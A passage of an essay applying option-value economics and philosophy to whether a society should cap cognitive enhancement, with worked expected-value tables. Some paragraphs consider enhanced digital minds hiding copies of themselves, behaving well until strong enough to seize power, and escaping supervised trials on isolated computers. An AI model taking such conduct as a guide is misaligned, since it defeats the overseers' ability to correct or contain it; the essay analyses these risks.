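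His next example is personal identity. Some philosophers hold that an act can be wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Dickens thinks this view fails if there is no deep fact about whether someone is the same person over time, since changing a life would then be much like replacing one person with another. Derek Parfit, who did most to develop this scepticism, thought that once people know all the physical and psychological connections between someone's past and present, there may be nothing more to discover. In that case, capped minds might already understand identity about as well as anyone could, but they would still have to decide what to care about.

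If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, adding another does not increase total welfare. The total can also depend on the order in which someone counts. Suppose there are infinitely many people with a welfare of 1 and infinitely many with a welfare of −1. Someone who alternates between the two groups, starting with a happy person, gets a running total that stays between 0 and 1. Someone who counts two happy people for every unhappy one gets a total that grows without limit, even though both eventually count the same people.

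Physicists do not currently think that anyone's actions could have infinite effects. Dickens points out that they might be wrong, and that any nonzero chance multiplied by an infinite value is infinite. More observations could make the chance smaller but not zero. He hopes for a mathematical solution to this problem.

Mathematicians have found an obstacle that intelligence cannot remove. A good ranking of infinite sequences of lives or generations should be able to compare any two sequences, count a change as better if someone gains and nobody loses, and rank a sequence the same if two people in it swap places. In separate papers, William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed that nobody can explicitly construct a ranking that does all this. An uncapped mind would also have to give up one of these requirements, though it might choose more wisely which one.

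Dickens is confident that facts will settle most disputes, but this is harder to believe in other cases. For example, he suspects that classical utilitarians and people who give priority to reducing suffering would agree if they could measure experiences directly. But two people could accept the same measurements and still disagree about how much happiness would make up for an hour of agony.

He concedes that some of his basic principles, such as the equal importance of everyone's experiences, do not seem to depend on any fact people could discover. His greatest worry about the future is that most of the people in control will not care enough to use their resources to help others. That worry is not about missing facts either, and a society could have this problem whether or not it capped their intelligence.

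## When a ceiling keeps options open and when it closes them

A society that does not know whether insects can suffer, or how to count copies of a person, has good reason to avoid decisions it cannot undo. This is the usual argument for a temporary ceiling, which people can lift later. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to develop wild land worked out when this reasoning holds.

### What waiting is worth

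Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that in some important cases, uncertainty about a project's environmental costs itself lowers the project's net benefits, so an efficient policy will restrict it. This happens, for example, when a project would do permanent damage and people could soon learn how serious that damage would be.

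The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest whose owner could clear it for farming but could not then restore it. Nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. If the owner leaves it standing for now and it proves valuable, keeping it is worth 320 in total and clearing it later is worth 140. If it proves to have little value, keeping it is worth 60 and clearing it later is still worth 140. If the two possibilities are equally likely, vowing today to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average, while waiting to find out is worth 230, because the owner can still clear the forest if it proves to have little value.

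Waiting is never worse for a forest's owner than vowing to keep the forest forever, because an owner who waits can always go on keeping it. For the same reason, a temporary ceiling seems better than a permanent one.

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, define option value as the gain from being able to learn about benefits that development would destroy. They mention a wild relative of corn that botanists found in a remote part of Mexico that was due to be developed. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back every year. A successful hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion a year, because they would no longer have to replant. Nobody could have counted that benefit before the discovery, and developing the land first would have destroyed it.

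The gain from waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. Someone who could regrow the forest might as well clear it now and change her mind later. Someone who can't learn more gains nothing by waiting.

### A worked case

The same arithmetic applies to a ceiling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lifting the ceiling is worth 60 if greater minds turn out well (probability 0.7) and −100 if they turn out badly (probability 0.3). Nobody could reverse a bad result. Keeping the ceiling is worth 10 either way. The society can also wait, which reduces the value of what follows by 2.

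| What the society does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the ceiling now | 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 | 12 |
| Keeps it permanently | 10 | 10 |
| Waits, learns everything, then chooses | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 − 2 | 43 |
| Waits, learns nothing, then lifts it anyway | 12 − 2 | 10 |
| Waits, learns everything, never lifts it | 10 − 2 | 8 |

Waiting is by far the best choice for a society that can learn and act on what it learns, but the worst for one that will never lift the ceiling whatever it finds out.

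A real society would probably meet each condition only partly. Let *q* be the probability that its research gives the right answer about whether greater minds would turn out well, and *r* the probability that it lifts the ceiling after a favourable answer. After an unfavourable answer, it keeps the ceiling. Waiting is then worth

8 + *r*(68*q* − 33).

If the research is always right but the society has only a 50 per cent chance of acting on it, waiting is worth 25.5. If the research is right only 60 per cent of the time but the society always acts on it, waiting is worth 15.8. Both are better than lifting the ceiling today, which is worth 12. But if the society has both weaknesses, waiting is worth only 11.9.

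The answer also depends on how much people value what greater minds might bring. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests which found that the chance to learn justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than how people valued forests. Someone who shares Vaccari's doubts about posthuman goods might value successfully lifting the ceiling at 15 instead of 60. Waiting for full information would then be worth 11.5, barely more than a permanent ceiling.

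### Keeping the ability to do better

The owner of the forest knows what she wants and lacks only facts, but Wei Dai thinks humanity is also very far from knowing what it ought to want. He argues that the most important thing to preserve for now is "normative option value", the ability to act on a better understanding of ethics once people have one. That takes resources and freedom as well as patience, since a society that understood ethics but had handed all power to a dictator could do little with the knowledge.

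A ceiling can protect this ability by preventing an enhanced person from taking over. It can also weaken the ability if people need greater minds to understand ethics, or if the ceiling leaves them too poor to act on much of what they learn. One of Dai's critics argues that anyone who took his strategy seriously would have much the same priorities as a classical liberal, including democracy, free speech and economic growth. Dai thinks the overlap may be a coincidence, since he also wants people to base their moral views on careful philosophy. Either way, a society that banned arguments for lifting the ceiling would lose much of the ability the ceiling was supposed to protect.

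### Judging a change that nobody has been through

Capped minds may be unable to learn some of what they most want to know. Blackford draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, which is about experiences that give people knowledge they can get in no other way and also change the standards by which they judge the experience. In Paul's best-known example, you have the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. But they now judge it by a vampire's standards, so they might say this whatever they had lost.

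If radical enhancement is like this, some of the relevant information will never arrive while people wait. This may reduce the value of waiting only slightly, because most of that value in the worked case comes from avoiding disaster. Suppose successfully lifting the ceiling would lead to a future worth either 120 or nothing, with equal probability, and only the people living in it could tell which. The average is still 60. A society that learned only whether greater minds were safe would still get 43 from waiting. If it could also learn in advance what life with them would be like, it would get 46.5.

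Capped minds can study many kinds of danger without knowing what it is like to be enhanced. They can test whether a computer is secure, for example, or how quickly one person could take over a power grid. Other dangers are harder to foresee. Blackford worries that enhanced and unenhanced people might lose the spontaneous empathy that humans mostly feel for one another, and that this could lead to hostility and civil strife.

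People might also discover too late that they had misjudged their own values. A commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagines a school student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for over ten years and finds in her first month that she hates it. She can still change careers. The commenter compares her to a civilisation that decides only happiness counts and turns the whole universe, including its own members, into matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, leaving nobody to notice the mistake.

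Blackford points out that people often make transformative choices, such as having children or joining the army, and that their present values usually include some openness to change. They can make these choices partly because they have watched other people make them first. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration, as when someone trains to become a doctor, and adventure, as when a young American travels round Europe to "find herself". Nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so for now it can only be a risky adventure.

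Under a strict ceiling, nobody could exceed the limit and report what greater minds are like, so the thousandth generation would know no more about them than the first.

A society that capped cognitive growth might also fail to notice that it needed greater minds. In 1984 the philosopher Jonathan Glover suggested that humans might one day reach the limit of their ability to understand the universe, and that their descendants might then be grateful if earlier generations had raised human intelligence. A society that required evidence of such a limit before raising its cap could wait a very long time, since slowing progress looks much the same whether or not it is approaching a limit.

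### Whether anyone would let go

Even a society that learned greater minds were safe might keep its ceiling, because some people would gain from it. Under a ceiling at the human maximum, nobody could overtake the most capable people alive. The inspectors who enforce it would have access to everyone's computers, and founders who never die could hold office for as long as the rule lasts. These people would probably have the most influence over whether the ceiling is repealed.

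Winston Oswald-Drummond makes a related argument about human extinction in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* (2023). Some people think that humanity should survive even if its future might be terrible, because later generations will know more and can always choose to end civilisation. He replies that the people in a terrible future are very unlikely to have the ability or motivation to reflect carefully and agree to do that. If they had both, their future would probably not be so terrible. He quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argue similarly that most of the harm in possible futures would come from indifferent or malicious agents, and that these agents would make worse decisions than people could make now.

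His argument carries over to ceilings quite well, since a society under a bad government may be the one that most needs greater minds and is least likely to permit them. The argument does not show that options are worthless, though one commenter complains that the title could make readers think it does.

Suppose when the society learns it can safely lift the ceiling, it is equally likely to have a good government or a bad one. Life under the ceiling is worth 30 with the good government and −10 with the bad one, so the average is still 10. Lifting the ceiling makes the future worth 60 under either government. If each government has a 50% chance of lifting it, waiting is worth 25.5. If the good government is certain to lift it and the bad one is certain not to, the overall chance is still 50%, but waiting is worth only 18.5.

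A bad government might also lift the ceiling only for its own members. Another commenter says an option can have negative value if it lets someone do something terrible. A third says the case for option value is strongest when a person is keeping her own options open. The owner of the forest will probably want much the same things next year, but supporters of a temporary ceiling are leaving the decision to people whose values they cannot predict.

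Repeal would be even harder if machines enforced the ceiling, because they might treat a campaign for repeal as an attack on the rule. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) discusses how the early settlement of space could also lock in values and the distribution of power. If the society had sent enforcement machines to a colony a hundred light years away, the colony would not learn of a repeal for at least a century, and its machines might reject the message as false.

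A government might also raise a ceiling once, enjoy some of the benefits and then refuse to raise it again. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from Forethought, argues against assuming that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. A society that settled for a future worth 25 when it could have had one worth 60 would not seem like a disaster to its members, and they might feel little pressure to change it.

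### Capping greater minds again

Opponents of the ceiling could also appeal to option value, by proposing to lift the ceiling now and restore it if things go wrong. This would be an excellent plan if it were possible. Suppose the authorities could restore the ceiling in the bad case, but only after enough damage to leave a future worth 5 instead of 10. Lifting the ceiling now would then be worth 43.5, slightly more than waiting for full information.

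But an enhanced person may not cooperate. In a digital society, she could hide a copy of herself, and one surviving copy would be enough to start again. If a million enhanced persons each have a one-in-100,000 chance of hiding a copy successfully, the chance that none of them will is only about 0.005 per cent. The authorities might also be unwilling to try, since it would mean damaging the minds of a million people who had done nothing illegal at the time.

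Enhanced people may also stop wanting to go back. Fabiano (2018) argues in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* that deep changes to people's moral dispositions could reinforce themselves and become irreversible, because they affect motivation. For example, a drug that made people much more cooperative might also make them more willing to undergo further modifications. Greater intelligence need not change motives so directly, but someone who comes to love thoughts that only an enhanced mind can have will probably object to losing them.

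So both choices may be irreversible. The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate change, where governments can't recover money spent on controlling emissions, but also can't reverse some of the warming that happens while they wait. In such cases, it is unclear what a policy of avoiding irreversible steps would require. People have to compare how likely each irreversible outcome is and how bad it would be.

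A ceiling that ordinary people enforce keeps more options open than a hostile superintelligence would. People could end the ceiling even after a thousand years if enough of them changed their minds, but they could do nothing if a superintelligence had killed or permanently subdued them. This advantage shrinks as enforcement passes to machines that no one can switch off. Such a ceiling could be as hard to escape as a hostile superintelligence, although life under it might be much better.

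### The price of delay

The loss from waiting was only 2 in the worked case, but some estimates of the true loss are enormous. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom imagined ten billion people living around each star in our local supercluster of galaxies, or about 10²³ people in all. On that assumption, each second's delay in settling those stars means about a hundred trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom still concluded that safety matters much more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

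Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) is about a loss that people could never make up. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Travellers who left today at almost the speed of light could in principle reach galaxies now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and each year's delay brings that limit about one light year closer. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the fraction lost each year is roughly

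3 × 1/16,500,000,000, or one part in 5.5 billion.

If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, each year of delay puts three or four of them out of reach. At that rate, a delay of 10,000 years would lose less than two-millionths of the total, and it would take about 55 million years to lose 1 per cent.

A ceiling causes these losses only if it delays settlement. Capped minds may be able to build starships but might choose to wait until they had decided on the rules that colonists would take with them.

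The delay matters much more to people who are alive during it. About sixty million people die each year. If greater minds could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in sixty million preventable deaths. Bostrom accepted that speed becomes more important for anyone who cares mainly about people who already exist. Digital persons who live indefinitely would lose less, since most would still exist when the ceiling was lifted.

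The greatest expected loss from waiting may come from the chance that a temporary ceiling becomes permanent. If a permanent ceiling would forfeit half the value of the future, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is an expected loss of 0.05 per cent of that value. That is about 275 times the share of the reachable universe lost in a 10,000-year delay.

A society that waits therefore needs to learn whether greater minds are safe before its ceiling becomes permanent. Suppose learning this takes a century on average. If the ceiling has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming permanent each year, the society will probably learn in time, and waiting is worth about 40 in the worked case. If the yearly chance is one in 100, waiting is worth 25.5. If it is one in ten, waiting is worth about 11, and the society would do slightly better to lift the ceiling at once.

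### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date can stop a ceiling from lasting by inertia. This matters most when opinion is divided. If changing the law takes a two-thirds majority, just over a third of voters can keep an ordinary ceiling in place, but the same share can end a ceiling that expires unless two-thirds vote to renew it.

An expiry date does not guarantee that a measure will end. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years, but it still expires every April and Parliament still renews it. A ceiling can also expire too early, before anyone has learned whether greater minds are safe. Society then takes the same risk it could have taken at the start, and has lost any benefits it would have gained in the meantime.

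A scheduled review avoids this by having people look at the evidence before they decide. Aldred suggests that designers of a long reflection study how existing institutions came about, including two treaties that happen to require such reviews. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, requires its members to reassess their controls at least every four years in light of new science. They have repeatedly changed the controls as a result, though mostly to make them stricter.

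The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer parallel to a ceiling, since it forbids most of its members to acquire a dangerous capability and relies on inspectors. It came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, as the nuclear-armed members wanted. The extension may well have been right, but it shows how a scheduled review can make a temporary rule permanent.

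Reviews would be more useful if the society announced in advance what evidence would lead it to lift the ceiling. Capped minds would need to be able to check that evidence. If the law required proof that every possible greater mind was safe, the ceiling would never be lifted.

### Gradual rises and small trials

A society could also raise the ceiling a little at a time. Fisher and Krutilla found that when developers can divide up land, the prospect of learning more justifies preserving a larger share of it, though not necessarily all. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), the economist Michael Hanemann showed that some conclusions about option value change when people can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing. Results from all-or-nothing models, including the worked case, may therefore not hold for a ceiling that can rise in small steps.

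Blackford favours reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, so that people can assess the results at each stage and decide whether to continue. People slightly above the old limit could also serve as the role models that a strict ceiling rules out. They would be close enough to everyone else to explain what had changed, and could judge the next small step better than anyone below them.

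Small steps are also safer if people can recover from small mistakes. Suppose that ability at the human maximum is 100 and that minds become dangerous at some unknown level, equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Suppose also that the authorities can restrain anyone up to 5 points above that level. If they raise the ceiling 5 points at a time and stop at the first sign of danger, they will always be able to recover. If they raise it straight to 150, they have a 45 per cent chance of losing control.

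Raising a ceiling in steps works only if the danger shows before the next rise. An enhanced person who planned to seize power might behave perfectly until the ceiling was high enough for her to succeed. Rises also need to be far enough apart for slow effects to appear, but many people want the benefits within their lifetimes. And a long series of reasonable steps might lead to a society that would have appalled the people who took the first one.

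Small supervised trials would provide more information sooner. A few volunteers could exceed the ceiling for a limited time on isolated computers, while the rest of society remained under it. In the worked case, suppose that a trial costs 2 and reveals whether greater minds would turn out well, but that if they would turn out badly, there is a probability *e* that the volunteers escape and cause the full catastrophe. The trial is then worth

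43 − 33*e*.

Even with a 10 per cent chance of escape, this comes to 39.7. A trial looks especially good for a society that could learn nothing by waiting, since the alternatives are worth only 10 or 12. But if the catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead of −100, a trial is better than a permanent ceiling only if the chance of escape is below about 11 per cent, and nobody would know how to estimate that chance for a mind cleverer than its guards.

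Trials can also mislead. Fabiano warns that changes that look good in individuals can have the opposite effect on groups. A drug that makes people more cooperative may make them more loyal to their own group and so less willing to cooperate with outsiders. If ten enhanced volunteers got on well with their supervisors in a trial, that would be weak evidence of how a billion enhanced people in rival countries would behave.

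The supervisors would also have to decide what happens to the volunteers at the end. The volunteers might all agree beforehand to return to normal and then beg not to. A digital society could keep an unenhanced copy of each volunteer, who could question her enhanced counterpart about choices they had both made before the trial. The copy could probably tell whether her counterpart still cared about the same people and kept the same promises, but she would be less able to tell whether any new values were an improvement.

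A commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests holding future societies to the values of people in 2026 as a safeguard, because if almost everyone came to want something that people now would hate, some fanatical ideology would probably have taken over. But the commenter concedes that the idea needs work, since past civilisations that did the same might have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands. Every review of a ceiling would face the same problem. Reviewers might reject real moral progress if they used only the old standards, but if they used only the volunteers' new standards, they might approve of almost anything the enhancement had done to the volunteers.
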